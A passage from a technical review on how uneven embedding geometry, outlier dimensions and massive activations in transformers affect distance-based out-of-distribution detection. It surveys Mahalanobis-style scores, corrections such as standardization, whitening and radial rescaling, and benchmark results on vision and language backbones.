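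On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the features of GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds. Trying candidates in random order also succeeded but took more than an hour, and an earlier gradient-based method recovered none of the prompts. SIPIT was equally accurate on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, where it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

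Recovering the exact input rules out feature collapse for the prompts tested, and does so more convincingly than a search for collisions. It is much weaker evidence that a simple head can use the information. SIPIT can rerun the full model thousands of times, whereas a Mahalanobis score is computed once from a single vector. SIPIT also only has to separate prompts that share all their earlier tokens at each step, which is easier than telling familiar prompts from unfamiliar ones.

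SIPIT also needs the features at every position of the prompt, while a detector usually compresses them into one vector, such as the last-token state or an average. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the last-token state alone determines the prompt, but they leave an efficient recovery method to future work. They also list vision transformers as an open problem, so image backbones have no comparable guarantee against collapse.

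## Uneven embedding geometry in transformers and its effect on distances

Decoder-only language models almost never give two different prompts the same features, so detecting unfamiliar prompts by distance depends on whether the distance reflects the differences between their features. Often it does not, because transformer embeddings (the feature vectors of tokens, sentences or images) concentrate in a few directions, a property called anisotropy. Much of this anisotropy comes from outlier dimensions, which are single feature coordinates whose values are far larger or more variable than the rest.

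### How to measure anisotropy

The oldest of the common measures is the mean cosine similarity of random pairs of embeddings u and v:

mean cosine = average of (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

If embeddings spread evenly around the origin, two random ones are nearly perpendicular, and the mean cosine similarity between pairs is close to 0. If the mean is close to 1, the embeddings all point in almost the same direction.

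Another measure is variance explained, the share of the total variance that lies along the first few principal directions. IsoScore, which William Rudman and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines the variances λ_i along all d principal directions into one number. It simplifies to

IsoScore = [ (Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i² − 1 ] / (d − 1)

This equals 1 when all the variances are equal and 0 when the features vary in only one direction.

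These measures can disagree completely. Take features with 768 independent, normally distributed coordinates, the number in the standard BERT model. All have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except for one:

| The exceptional coordinate | Mean cosine | IsoScore | Variance in first direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 100, standard deviation 1 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 50 | 0 | 0.001 | 77% |

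An offset shared by all embeddings affects the mean cosine, while the other two measures are unaffected by it and depend only on uneven spread. The difference matters for detection because a coordinate with a very large variance changes which inputs count as close, whereas a shared offset may have little effect. The offset cancels when one feature vector is subtracted from another, so it does not affect Euclidean distance. It pushes cosine similarities into a narrow range near 1 but need not change their order much.

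### How one dimension hides a shift

The features in the table's second row show how much damage this can do. The raw squared distance from the mean is the sum of the 768 squared coordinates. An ordinary coordinate adds 1 on average and the outlier adds 50² = 2,500, for an average of 3,267. The square of a normal variable with standard deviation σ has variance 2σ⁴, so the standard deviation of the sum is

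√(2·50⁴ + 2·767) ≈ 3,536

Suppose unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones by a shift of three standard deviations in each of ten ordinary coordinates. This shift adds 10 · 3² = 90 to the squared distance on average, which is only 0.03 standard deviations of the squared distance. As an OOD score, the raw distance therefore has an AUROC of about 0.53, barely above chance.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation standardizes the features. The squared distance then averages 768 with a standard deviation of 39. The same shift still adds 90, which is now 2.3 standard deviations, and the AUROC rises to about 0.94. The features already contained the information before standardization, so this is a masked difference rather than feature collapse.

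Standardization isn't always an improvement. If the shift were instead three standard deviations in the outlier dimension, it would add 22,500 to the raw squared distance, which is 6.4 standard deviations of that squared distance. After standardization, it would add only 9, or 0.2 standard deviations of the standardized squared distance. Standardization helps when unfamiliar inputs differ in the ordinary coordinates, but nobody knows in advance whether they will.

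### Rogue dimensions in language models

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed in *All Bark and No Bite* that a few coordinates, which they called rogue dimensions, dominate the cosine similarity between embeddings in transformer language models. They drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles and split each pair's cosine similarity into the contributions of individual coordinates, u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). In the last layer of GPT-2, the mean cosine similarity was 0.885, and one of the 768 coordinates accounted for 76% of it. In two late layers of XLNet, another transformer, one coordinate accounted for more than 99%. Word2Vec and GloVe, older models that give each word a single fixed vector, had no dominant coordinate.

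A high mean could still come from a harmless offset, so they also tested which coordinates make similarity vary from pair to pair. They removed the coordinates that contributed most and correlated the remaining similarity with the original. In BERT's second-to-last layer, the remaining similarity explained only 5% of the variance in the original after they removed one coordinate. In GPT-2's last layer, it explained 82% after they removed one coordinate and 23% after they removed three. One to three coordinates therefore largely determined which tokens counted as similar.

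Setting the same dominant dimensions to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the probabilities of the predicted tokens. The values in these dimensions often depended on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text. A raw distance between last-token states could therefore separate prompts that end in a full stop from prompts that don't, whatever their subject.

But strong anisotropy does not always ruin a ranking, because small differences between high similarities can still put the right items first. In *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025) searched 1,000 Spanish recordings for spoken words, using cosine similarity between features from the speech model XLSR-53. Each word occurred in ten of the recordings. With the best layer, 55% of the top ten results were correct, compared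 with 17% for a standard acoustic representation. The search also worked in late layers where one coordinate averaged more than 27,000 and nearly all similarities were almost equal.

### Massive activations in recent models

Newer language models can contain far larger values. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ran 27 open models on the same 5,000 texts and recorded the largest absolute value anywhere in each network. It ranged from 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 696,320 in Google's Gemma-3-27B. Within a family, larger models usually had higher peaks, but differences between families were much greater. Among Qwen models of similar size, peaks rose from version 2.5 to version 3 and then fell sharply in version 3.5. Choosing a larger or newer model does not by itself remove the problem.

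Chen and colleagues also checked for massive activations, usually defined as values above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median of the same token's vector. They found them in 20 of the 24 models in their main analysis. Massive activations occur on a few tokens, often the first in the text, whereas an outlier dimension can be extreme across many tokens.

Measured activation values depend on which tokens are included. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only about 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, although *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found massive activations in the Llama model too. Li and Subramani recorded activations only at the positions of chosen words. Llama places a special start marker before the text, so its first token is never a word, whereas Qwen2.5 adds no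 such marker by default and its spike can fall on the first word. This difference probably explains part of the gap.

In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, very few principal directions accounted for more than 90% of the variance. Yet halfway through the network, a linear classifier still identified the grammatical form of English words, such as plural or past tense, with 96% accuracy. Representations can therefore look collapsed when judged by variance explained, even though the information in them is only masked.

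A 2026 comparison that singles out OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B needs similar care. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured the length of the mean embedding vector in six models. It was 21.99 for GPT-OSS-120B, 2.18 for the small model SmolLM2-135M and at most 0.35 for the other four. Shravan describes GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model, leaving out SmolLM2. But the length of the mean depends on the scale of the embeddings. If all vectors have similar length, the mean cosine is roughly

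mean cosine ≈ (length of mean vector)² / (typical length)²

The mean cosine for GPT-OSS-120B was only 0.05, which implies a typical vector length of about 98. Its mean vector is long because all its vectors are long. SmolLM2 had a mean cosine of 0.45 and was by that measure the most anisotropic of the six. The comparison covers only input embeddings, the fixed vectors a model looks up for each token before any processing, so it provides no evidence about the later features that an uncertainty head would use.

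### Competing explanations

Sun and colleagues trace massive activations to the architecture. Most current language models are pre-norm transformers, in which each block reads a normalized copy of a token's hidden vector h and adds its output F to the unnormalized original:

h_new = h + F(normalized h)

In the Llama and Qwen models they studied, one or two early blocks write extreme values into a few coordinates. Later blocks only add to the total, so these values persist until blocks near the end cancel them with values of opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the early block's output in an affected coordinate is approximately

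λ · (s · normalized h)²

where λ is very large and the direction s is nearly the same for all the affected coordinates. Only tokens whose vectors align with s get a spike, and all the affected coordinates spike together.

The strongest evidence for this account is an experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which changing the normalization suppressed massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces massive activations to a single layer and links them to that layer's normalization and weights. But Chen and colleagues found that they rise suddenly in some model families, such as Qwen2.5, and gradually in others, such as Gemma, so one mechanism may not explain every model.

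Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, look for an explanation of anisotropy in learning dynamics instead. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less between training checkpoints than those of rare tokens, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and movement. They then model embeddings as samples near a curved surface. If the samples stay close to one point, the surface around them is almost flat. Training then mostly strengthens the directions along the surface, called tangent directions, and the features concentrate in them.

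To test this, Bernas and colleagues estimated tangent directions from the models' activations during training. These directions captured more of the gradient, the signal that updates the weights, than an equal number of control directions. The result fits the theory, but it is correlational and does not show that balancing word frequencies would remove anisotropy. The frequency effect was also weak or absent in EuroBERT, a multilingual model trained to fill in masked words. Bernas and colleagues list other possible causes of anisotropy from earlier work, including rare-token gradients, sharing weights between input and output embeddings, and self-attention itself.

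The two accounts are compatible, since one concerns spikes on a few tokens and the other a broader concentration of embeddings. Neither establishes whether extreme dimensions carry useful information. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work found that massive activations hardly depend on the input and act like constant bias terms. Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, argue that some extreme dimensions encode the subject of a text. In the Gemma-2-2B model, one such dimension responded strongly to topic words such as "biology" and "respiration".

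Roh and colleagues also set single coordinates to zero throughout the network. Zeroing the most important one for each subject cut Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions from 73% to 22%. The network therefore depends on that coordinate, but the coordinate may not encode the subject, since zeroing a constant that later layers use would have the same effect. Still, the topic words are a reason for a detector to rescale outlier dimensions instead of deleting them.

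### What each correction repairs

Users of frozen features can correct their geometry before measuring distances. The simplest correction is centring, which subtracts the mean of the training features from every vector. This removes the offset the vectors share, which changes cosine similarity and any score that first scales vectors to length 1 (see the section on vision models). It leaves unequal variances unchanged. Timkey and van Schijndel tested corrections by comparing cosine similarities with human ratings of word similarity. Centring helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions had extreme variance.

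Standardization centres the features and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. It was the most successful correction in that test and improved agreement with the ratings in nearly all layers. It works less well for rare spikes. If one token in a thousand has a value of 8,000 in some coordinate and the others have a standard deviation of 1, the overall standard deviation is about 253. Dividing by it nearly erases the differences between ordinary tokens in that coordinate. Computing the standard deviation without the spiking tokens avoids this.

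Standardization also leaves correlations between features in place. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99. The deviations (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally long, but the second is much more unusual because the features normally rise and fall together. Whitening removes the correlation and gives the two deviations squared distances of about 1 and 200. The Mahalanobis distance already includes this step, so standardizing the features first leaves it unchanged. Nearest-neighbour distances and the similarity functions of Gaussian processes do not include it. Gaussian processes are further complicated by the choice of kernel bandwidth, which is discussed with Gaussian process heads.

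#### The cost of whitening

Whitening multiplies a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 by 100, whether that direction contains noise or the signal that reveals unfamiliar inputs. In *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024) trained simple classifiers on sentence embeddings from eight models and seven datasets, with and without whitening. Whitening lowered average accuracy for every model, for example from 79.5% to 76.3% for BERT and from 81.5% to 66.2% for LLaMA. In comparisons of sentence meaning, it improved the BERT and LLaMA embeddings but worsened those of some models already tuned for such comparisons.

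Whitening is reversible when every direction has some variance, so it destroys no information, and a linear classifier with unlimited data could undo it. With limited data, however, the classifier has to learn from features in which noisy directions are as large as useful ones, which could explain the loss in classification accuracy. Forooghi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. LLaMA's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, and its accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points on the four datasets with more than 8,000 examples but by about 30 points on two with fewer than 6,000. The smallest dataset is an exception. Accuracy there fell by only 5 points, though it was just 72% before whitening.

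A drop in classification accuracy after whitening is also weak evidence about detection, because whitening magnifies the low-variance directions, which were the better ones for detection in Kamoi and Kobayashi's network. Whether whitening helps a detector depends on how much of the variation in those directions is noise, which ID accuracy does not measure.

#### Covariance shrinkage

When there are fewer examples than dimensions, whitening is not even well defined. One of Forooghi and colleagues' datasets has 3,777 sentences, so at least 320 of LLaMA's 4,096 directions have an estimated variance of exactly zero, and the covariance matrix has no inverse. Covariance shrinkage solves this by mixing the estimated covariance Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

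Σ_shrunk = (1 − ρ) Σ + ρ v I

Here v is the average variance over all dimensions and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0 the Mahalanobis distance uses full whitening, and with ρ = 1 it ranks inputs as the Euclidean distance does. Values in between limit how much whitening can magnify the directions with the least variance.

An outlier dimension can also make shrinkage less effective, because it inflates v. In the 768-dimension example, v is 4.3, and with ρ = 0.1 the shift of 90 is still 2.3 standard deviations. If the outlier's standard deviation were 1,000 instead of 50, v would be about 1,300. Shrinkage with the same ρ would then replace each ordinary variance of 1 with 131, and the shift would fall to 0.4 standard deviations. Standardizing before shrinking prevents this, since every coordinate then has variance 1.

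### Are LLaMA's embeddings isotropic?

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, concluded that LLaMA's embeddings are isotropic, meaning evenly spread, and that this is why cosine distance between them detects out-of-distribution (OOD) text so well. They measured the mean cosine of sentence embeddings on CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant. For LLaMA-7B it was 0.47 on the full set, 0.55 on the banking requests and 0.53 on the travel requests, while for RoBERTa-large it was at least 0.9989 on all three. These values support calling LLaMA's embeddings more isotropic than RoBERTa's, but not calling them isotropic. A mean cosine of 0.5 implies that the shared mean accounts for about half of an embedding's squared length, whereas evenly spread embeddings would have a mean cosine near 0.

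Forooghi and colleagues reported a seemingly opposite result. On a set of movie reviews, LLaMA2's embeddings had an IsoScore close to 0, which they describe as severe anisotropy. Whitening raised the score to almost 1, but it does this by construction because it equalizes the variances.

The choice of measure alone could produce both results. The mean cosine mainly reflects the offset, while IsoScore reflects only the spread. Features with a moderate offset and a few high-variance directions would have a mean cosine around 0.5 and an IsoScore near 0. Neither paper reports the other's measure. The papers also used different models and texts.

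The choice of layer could also matter. Both groups say their features come from the last layer, but that can mean either the hidden vector before the model's final normalization or the output after it, and normalization can change outlier dimensions drastically. In XLSR-53, the largest average value of any coordinate fell from over 28,000 in the second-to-last layer to 2 in the last.

Pooling, which turns many token vectors into one sentence vector, also affects IsoScore. Liu and colleagues took the last token's vector, which avoids a spike on the first token. Averaging over all tokens includes the spike, so a spike of 8,000 adds 800 to the average of a 10-token sentence and 200 to that of a 40-token sentence. This turns a nearly constant value into a high-variance feature that mostly reflects sentence length, which lowers IsoScore. The effect should be strongest in middle layers, because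 late blocks cancel most of the spike. Forooghi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with other kinds of pooling, so pooling is probably not the main reason for their low score.

Isotropy is not necessary for cosine distance to work, either. Liu and colleagues used cosine distance on frozen features from the same RoBERTa model, whose embeddings were almost parallel on CLINC150, and separated newsgroup posts from other kinds of text with an AUROC of 0.998. Isotropy may still help with harder cases, but showing that would require changing the geometry of a model's features while keeping the model and data fixed.

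## Detection experiments on pretrained vision models

The claim that large-scale pretraining largely solves near-OOD detection goes back to *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* by Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021). They used two datasets of small photographs, with CIFAR-100 as the reference dataset and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, and raised the best published AUROC on this pair from about 0.85 to 0.96. Their best backbone combined a convolutional network with a vision transformer (ViT) and was pretrained to classify ImageNet-21k, a collection of photographs in about 21,000 classes.

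The researchers first fine-tuned all the backbone's weights to classify CIFAR-100, then computed the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance on the features just before the final layer. Both steps use the CIFAR-100 labels. Softmax confidence from the same fine-tuned network already gave an AUROC of 0.92, so the distance score accounts for only the last 0.04 of the improvement. The researchers also tried to pick out the CIFAR-10 images by eye and estimated their own AUROC at 0.96, though they do not present this as the limit of human performance.

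Pretraining helped some architectures more than others. BiT, a large convolutional network also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than a standard ViT (91.6% against 91.0%) but detected CIFAR-10 less well (0.90 against 0.96). A ViT pretrained without labels reached 0.89 on detection, while a ViT pretrained with labels, whose fine-tuning was stopped early at about the same classification accuracy, reached 0.93.

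Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, tested frozen features on the same pair of datasets. The class-conditional Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.67 on a frozen ViT, compared with 0.94 after fine-tuning. The frozen ViT did worse than a residual network trained on CIFAR-100 without pretraining, which reached 0.75, but a small frozen BiT did better than both, at 0.81.

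### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Part of the frozen ViT's poor result was a masked difference. Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the label-free score from the class-conditional one:

S_rel(z) = S_class(z) − S_global(z)

They adapted the idea from an earlier method that compares an input's likelihood under two generative models. To see why the ordinary distance fails on near-OOD inputs, they split it into contributions from each principal direction, using the network trained only on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 images lay farther out than CIFAR-100 images along the 120 directions with the most variance. The two sets lay about equally far out along the remaining directions, which still contributed a large part of the total distance.

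Suppose, for example, that 100 of 768 directions separate the classes, and that the squared distance is on average 30 higher for OOD inputs than for in-distribution inputs, with the whole increase in those 100 directions. If the whitened coordinates are independent and normally distributed, using only the 100 directions gives an AUROC of about 0.91. Including the other 668 lowers the AUROC to about 0.70, because they add only random variation.

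Subtracting S_global removes most of this variation. Along a direction where all classes have the same mean, the variance within classes equals the overall variance, so a deviation adds the same amount to both scores and the subtraction cancels it. Along a direction that separates the classes, the overall variance is much larger than the variance within classes, so S_global grows little and most of the class-conditional distance remains.

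The relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.80 on the frozen ViT and from 0.71 to 0.82 on frozen CLIP features. It made detection slightly worse on the fine-tuned ViT. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the variation that the classes share.

After the subtraction, an input that is unusual only along the shared directions no longer stands out. The relative distance could therefore discard useful evidence, such as the differences along low-variance directions that distinguished SVHN images in Kamoi and Kobayashi's network.

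### Feature length and radial rescaling

On larger photographs, the Mahalanobis distance can fail for a different reason. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two backbones on ImageNet-1k, the standard 1,000-class dataset. SwinV2-B, a transformer that processes images in local windows, was more accurate (87.1%) than a ViT trained with the augreg recipe (84.5%). But on NINCO, a set of OOD photographs that people checked for ImageNet objects, the Mahalanobis distance had a higher FPR@95 on SwinV2-B (58.2%) than on the ViT (31.3%).

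Müller and Hein traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. These lengths varied a great deal, both within and between classes, whereas they would hardly vary within a class if each class followed a bell-shaped distribution in SwinV2-B's 1,024 dimensions. Inputs with short feature vectors had low distances whether they were ID or OOD. Plain black or single-colour images cause little activation in the network, so their feature vectors are short and the detector treats them as familiar. On SwinV2-B, the detector failed 10 of 17 tests with such simple synthetic images, meaning that it accepted at least 10% of the images in each of those tests.

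The correction, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the class means, covariance and distances. On SwinV2-B, this reduced the FPR@95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3% and the number of failed tests from 10 to 0. Across 44 models and five OOD sets, the mean FPR@95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Only three models did not benefit, including two augreg ViTs whose feature lengths already varied about as much as would be expected under a Gaussian distribution.

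Normalization adds no information to the features, so the improvement comes entirely from masked differences.

Janiak and colleagues turned this correction into a continuous family called radial rescaling:

z → z / ‖z‖^b

A vector of length r then has length r^(1−b) and the same direction. Setting b = 0 changes nothing, and b = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. Values in between reduce differences in length. For example, b = 0.5 turns lengths of 16 and 4 into 4 and 2. A negative b exaggerates the differences, which can help if length distinguishes OOD inputs. The best b varied widely between backbones and OOD sets and was sometimes negative.

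### Results across ImageNet backbones

Janiak and colleagues compared these scores on more than 20 backbones, with ImageNet-1k as the reference. They computed means and covariances from its training images and tested on its validation images and five OOD sets: NINCO, iNaturalist (plants and animals), SSB-Hard (classes that closely resemble ImageNet's), OpenImages-O (varied photographs) and Textures.

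The baselines were softmax confidence, nearest-neighbour distance and ViM, which combines distance with the classifier's output. ViM measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data, turns that amount into the logit of an extra "unknown" class, and applies softmax to all the logits.

The table gives the FPR@95 in percent, averaged over the five OOD sets. The first column is the average over 12 backbones, and each of the others shows one model. The EVA02 backbone in the table was trained to fill in masked parts of images and then to classify ImageNet-21k.

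| Score | Mean of 12 | ViT-B, ImageNet-21k then 1k | DINOv2 | EVA02, ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7 | 53.7 | 44.9 | 44.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 40.1 | 47.7 | 40.2 | 55.0 |
| ViM | 38.2 | 36.1 | 28.9 | 32.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 37.2 | 35.7 | 33.8 | 56.5 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 36.0 | 38.7 | 34.5 | 50.6 |
| Mahalanobis, chosen b | 35.3 | 35.8 | 33.8 | 50.6 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 37.2 | 37.6 | 41.4 | 36.7 |
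| Relative, chosen b | 35.8 | 37.5 | 41.4 | 37.7 |

On average, the distance scores clearly beat softmax confidence but differ little from one another. The choice of backbone matters more than the choice of distance score. Among the 12 models in the first column, the FPR@95 of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance ranged from 25.3% to 45.7%. All 12 had also been trained on ImageNet-1k labels, so that column includes no backbones that are new to the reference task. DINOv2 and this version of EVA02 had no final stage of training on those labels, and ViM was the best score in the table on both of them.

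The effect of training is clearest in three versions of the same ViT-B:

| Training data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k only | 45.7 | 45.0 |
| ImageNet-21k only | 53.2 | 39.8 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | 35.7 | 37.6 |

Pretraining on the larger dataset alone worsened detection with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance but improved it with the relative distance. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k then added 17.5 points with the ordinary distance and only 2.2 with the relative distance, so most of the apparent benefit of fine-tuning depended on the choice of score.

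This pattern does not hold for every backbone. On DINOv2, the relative distance performed 7.6 points worse than the ordinary one. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also found that fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet-1k worsened detection on three of four OOD sets. The section on fine-tuning covers narrower datasets.

Averages over the OOD sets also hide how hard near-OOD detection remains. With the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on DINOv2, the detector accepted 1.4% of iNaturalist images as in-distribution, but 77.3% of SSB-Hard images. It accepted more than half of SSB-Hard on every backbone Janiak and colleagues tested.

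### Where the signal lies

To find out which principal directions help the Mahalanobis distance, Janiak and colleagues measured how much more OOD inputs contribute to it than ID inputs along direction i, where the variance is λ_i:

S_i = (average squared OOD deviation − average squared ID deviation) / λ_i

They also recomputed the FPR@95 using only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance directions. The ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k alone did best when the score relied mainly on low-variance directions. Some backbones needed only a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the spectrum. These results are hard to reconcile with any fixed rule for discarding directions, since Ren and colleagues found the useful signal in the high-variance ones.

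A large S_i was not enough for good detection either. One version of the BEiTv2 backbone had greater separation than another along many directions but did not detect OOD images any better. S_i compares only averages, so ID and OOD scores can still overlap if they vary widely around those averages.

#### Predicting success from ID data

Janiak and colleagues then looked for a property of the ID features that predicts which backbones suit the Mahalanobis distance. They combined two measurements.

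Local intrinsic dimension estimates in how many directions the data spread around a typical point. If r_j is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, then

m = −1 / [ (1/k) Σ_j ln(r_j / r_k) ], with k = 50

and they average this over the dataset. The formula works because the number of evenly spread points within radius r grows as r^m. The ratio r_j/r_k is then about (j/k)^(1/m), and the average of its logarithm is about −1/m.

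The within-class spectral slope s measures how quickly the variance within classes falls from one principal direction to the next. It is the slope of the line that best fits ln λ_i against i, where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the within-class covariance in descending order. A steep slope means images of the same class differ mainly along a few directions.

Across backbones, a lower product m|s| was associated with a lower FPR@95 for the ordinary, label-free and relative distances. Computing m|s| requires no OOD images, so it could help someone choose a backbone before deployment.

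Janiak and colleagues also use the product to choose b for a given backbone. They compute it for values of b between −2 and 2 and pick the b at the most pronounced turning point, which is usually a maximum. A high product therefore usually identifies a good b, even though a low product identifies good backbones. They acknowledge that the relation across backbones need not hold within one, but this difference makes it harder to interpret the product as a cause of good detection. The chosen b beat both b = 0 and b = 1 on 7 of the 12 backbones in the table's first column, and the average gain over Mahalanobis++ was 0.7 points.

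A related attempt to predict detection from geometry did not carry over to large models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) predicted a shortlist of good detection scores for each model from eight measures of how tightly classes cluster and how well their means align with the classifier's weights. A predictor fitted to one small convolutional architecture worked well on another, but on 47 ImageNet models, random shortlists of the same length did about as well.

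Theories that assume tight, evenly spaced classes also require enough feature dimensions. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) noticed that an ID image tends to be close to one class mean and far from the others, while an OOD image is at more similar distances from all of them. They therefore added the variance of these distances to Mahalanobis++. Their explanation assumes that all class means are equally far apart, which requires at least 999 dimensions for 1,000 classes. ViT-B has only 768, and the difference in variance between ID and OOD images was smaller there. The score still had the best average on ImageNet over three backbones, so it can be useful where the theory does not strictly apply.

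### Evidence from intermediate layers

All the scores so far use features from the end of the network, but earlier layers may keep differences between inputs that the last layer loses. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on features from different layers of pretrained ViTs. When the new dataset differed from the pretraining data, deeper layers became less useful, and the best features came from inside the feedforward part of a transformer block rather than from the block's output. The experiments measured classification accuracy, so they show that earlier layers hold useful information but don't test whether a distance score can use it to detect OOD inputs.

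How much combining intermediate layers improves detection depends on the backbone. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that it helps with CLIP, but that the gain is limited for supervised and self-supervised ViTs because their representations often change abruptly between layers or are redundant.

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, instead measured whether an image's features change from layer to layer as they do for ID images. At each layer, they subtracted the mean features of the image's predicted class. A small network, trained only on ID images, predicted the remainder at the next layer, and large prediction errors marked the image as unusual. They removed the part of this score that Mahalanobis++ explained and added the rest to Mahalanobis++ with a fixed weight of 0.3.

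De la Jara and colleagues tested 38 backbones on four reference datasets, for a total of 152 cases. The combined score had a lower FPR@95 than Mahalanobis++ alone in 131 of them. The average FPR@95 fell from 24.8% to 19.2% for far-OOD inputs, but only from 42.9% to 40.8% for near-OOD inputs. They suggest that a near-OOD image often follows the usual path of a similar known class.

These gains could occur without feature collapse in the last layer, because the final features may contain the same evidence in a form that Mahalanobis++ hides.

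Choosing a layer is also risky without OOD examples. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) found that the most useful layers differed between medical and everyday images, and even between OOD sets for the same reference data. A detector that learned its layer weights from OOD examples had a mean AUROC of 0.98 on medical images but 0.54 on ImageNet, close to chance.

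Their alternative, PRISM, normalizes the features of several layers, joins them into one vector and finds its 512 main directions in the ID data. It then multiplies the Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared length of the component outside them. On the medical benchmarks, PRISM had a mean AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for Mahalanobis++. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, both scores had an AUROC of 0.90. The medical backbones were fairly small convolutional networks, so the large gain there is little evidence of how PRISM would perform on large pretrained ones.

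### Limits of the benchmark comparisons

Public backbones usually differ in several ways at once, such as parameter count, number of training images, training objective and input image size, so De la Jara and colleagues warn against treating comparisons between architectures as causal. Comparing the three versions of ViT-B is more informative because they share an architecture. But adding ImageNet-21k still changes the number of images, the number of classes and possibly the overlap with the OOD sets, which a later section examines.

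According to Müller and Hein, most of the OOD sets in this benchmark also contain some ImageNet objects, which they are supposed to exclude. If 10% of the images in an OOD set belong to ID classes, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of ID images will have an FPR@95 of about 9.5%. Krumpl and colleagues found that many of their detector's errors on everyday images came from such overlap or from classes that are hard to tell apart. On NINCO, which avoids most of this problem, normalization lowered the average FPR@95 by 10.9 points, compared with 7.6 across all five sets. Contamination can therefore hide real differences between scores as well as inflate error rates.

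High accuracy on ID images does not guarantee good detection, as SwinV2-B and BiT illustrate, so ranking backbones by accuracy is a poor substitute for testing detection directly. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe an earlier comparison of 56 ways of training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Detection improved with accuracy up to the standard training recipe, then worsened slightly with recipes that raised accuracy further through strong regularization, such as blending pairs of training images.

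Results can differ even for what appears to be the same model. Müller and Hein measured an accuracy of 84.5% and a Mahalanobis FPR@95 of 25.7% for an augreg ViT-B trained on ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet-1k. Janiak and colleagues tested the same type of model on the same five OOD sets and measured 78.5% and 35.7%. A difference in image preprocessing could explain this, since it would affect both accuracy and detection. The 10-point gap in FPR@95 is larger than the gap between most of the distance scores, so rankings are most reliable within a single study. Barkley and colleagues compare three sizes of DINOv3 within a single study, as described in the section on model size and pretraining data.

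## Detection experiments on pretrained language models

Language models output one feature vector per token, so a detector that compares whole texts has to pool these vectors first. The pooling method affects which texts count as close.

### From many token vectors to one

BERT and RoBERTa place a special classification token at the start of every text. Each token can attend to all the others, so the classification token's vector can reflect the whole text. In LLaMA and Qwen, tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so the first token's vector depends on that token alone and is the same for all texts that begin with the same start marker. Pooling with that vector would cause feature collapse, so researchers use the last token's vector or the mean of all the token vectors instead.

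The mean is less sensitive than the last token's vector to how a text ends, but it depends on length. If token vectors were independent draws from one distribution, the mean of n of them would have a variance proportional to 1/n in every direction. With 200-token reference texts, a 20-token text from the same distribution would then have, on average, ten times their squared Mahalanobis distance, and the detector would flag it just for being short. Real tokens are correlated, which weakens this effect.

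Averaging can also dilute the part of a text that matters. If a prompt contains 950 tokens and the model's answer has 50, a shift in all the answer's vectors moves the overall mean by only 5% of that shift. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which presents a method for spotting answers that a source passage does not support, averages over the answer's tokens only. The other tokens are the same for supported and unsupported answers to the same question.

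### Fine-tuned RoBERTa on requests to an assistant

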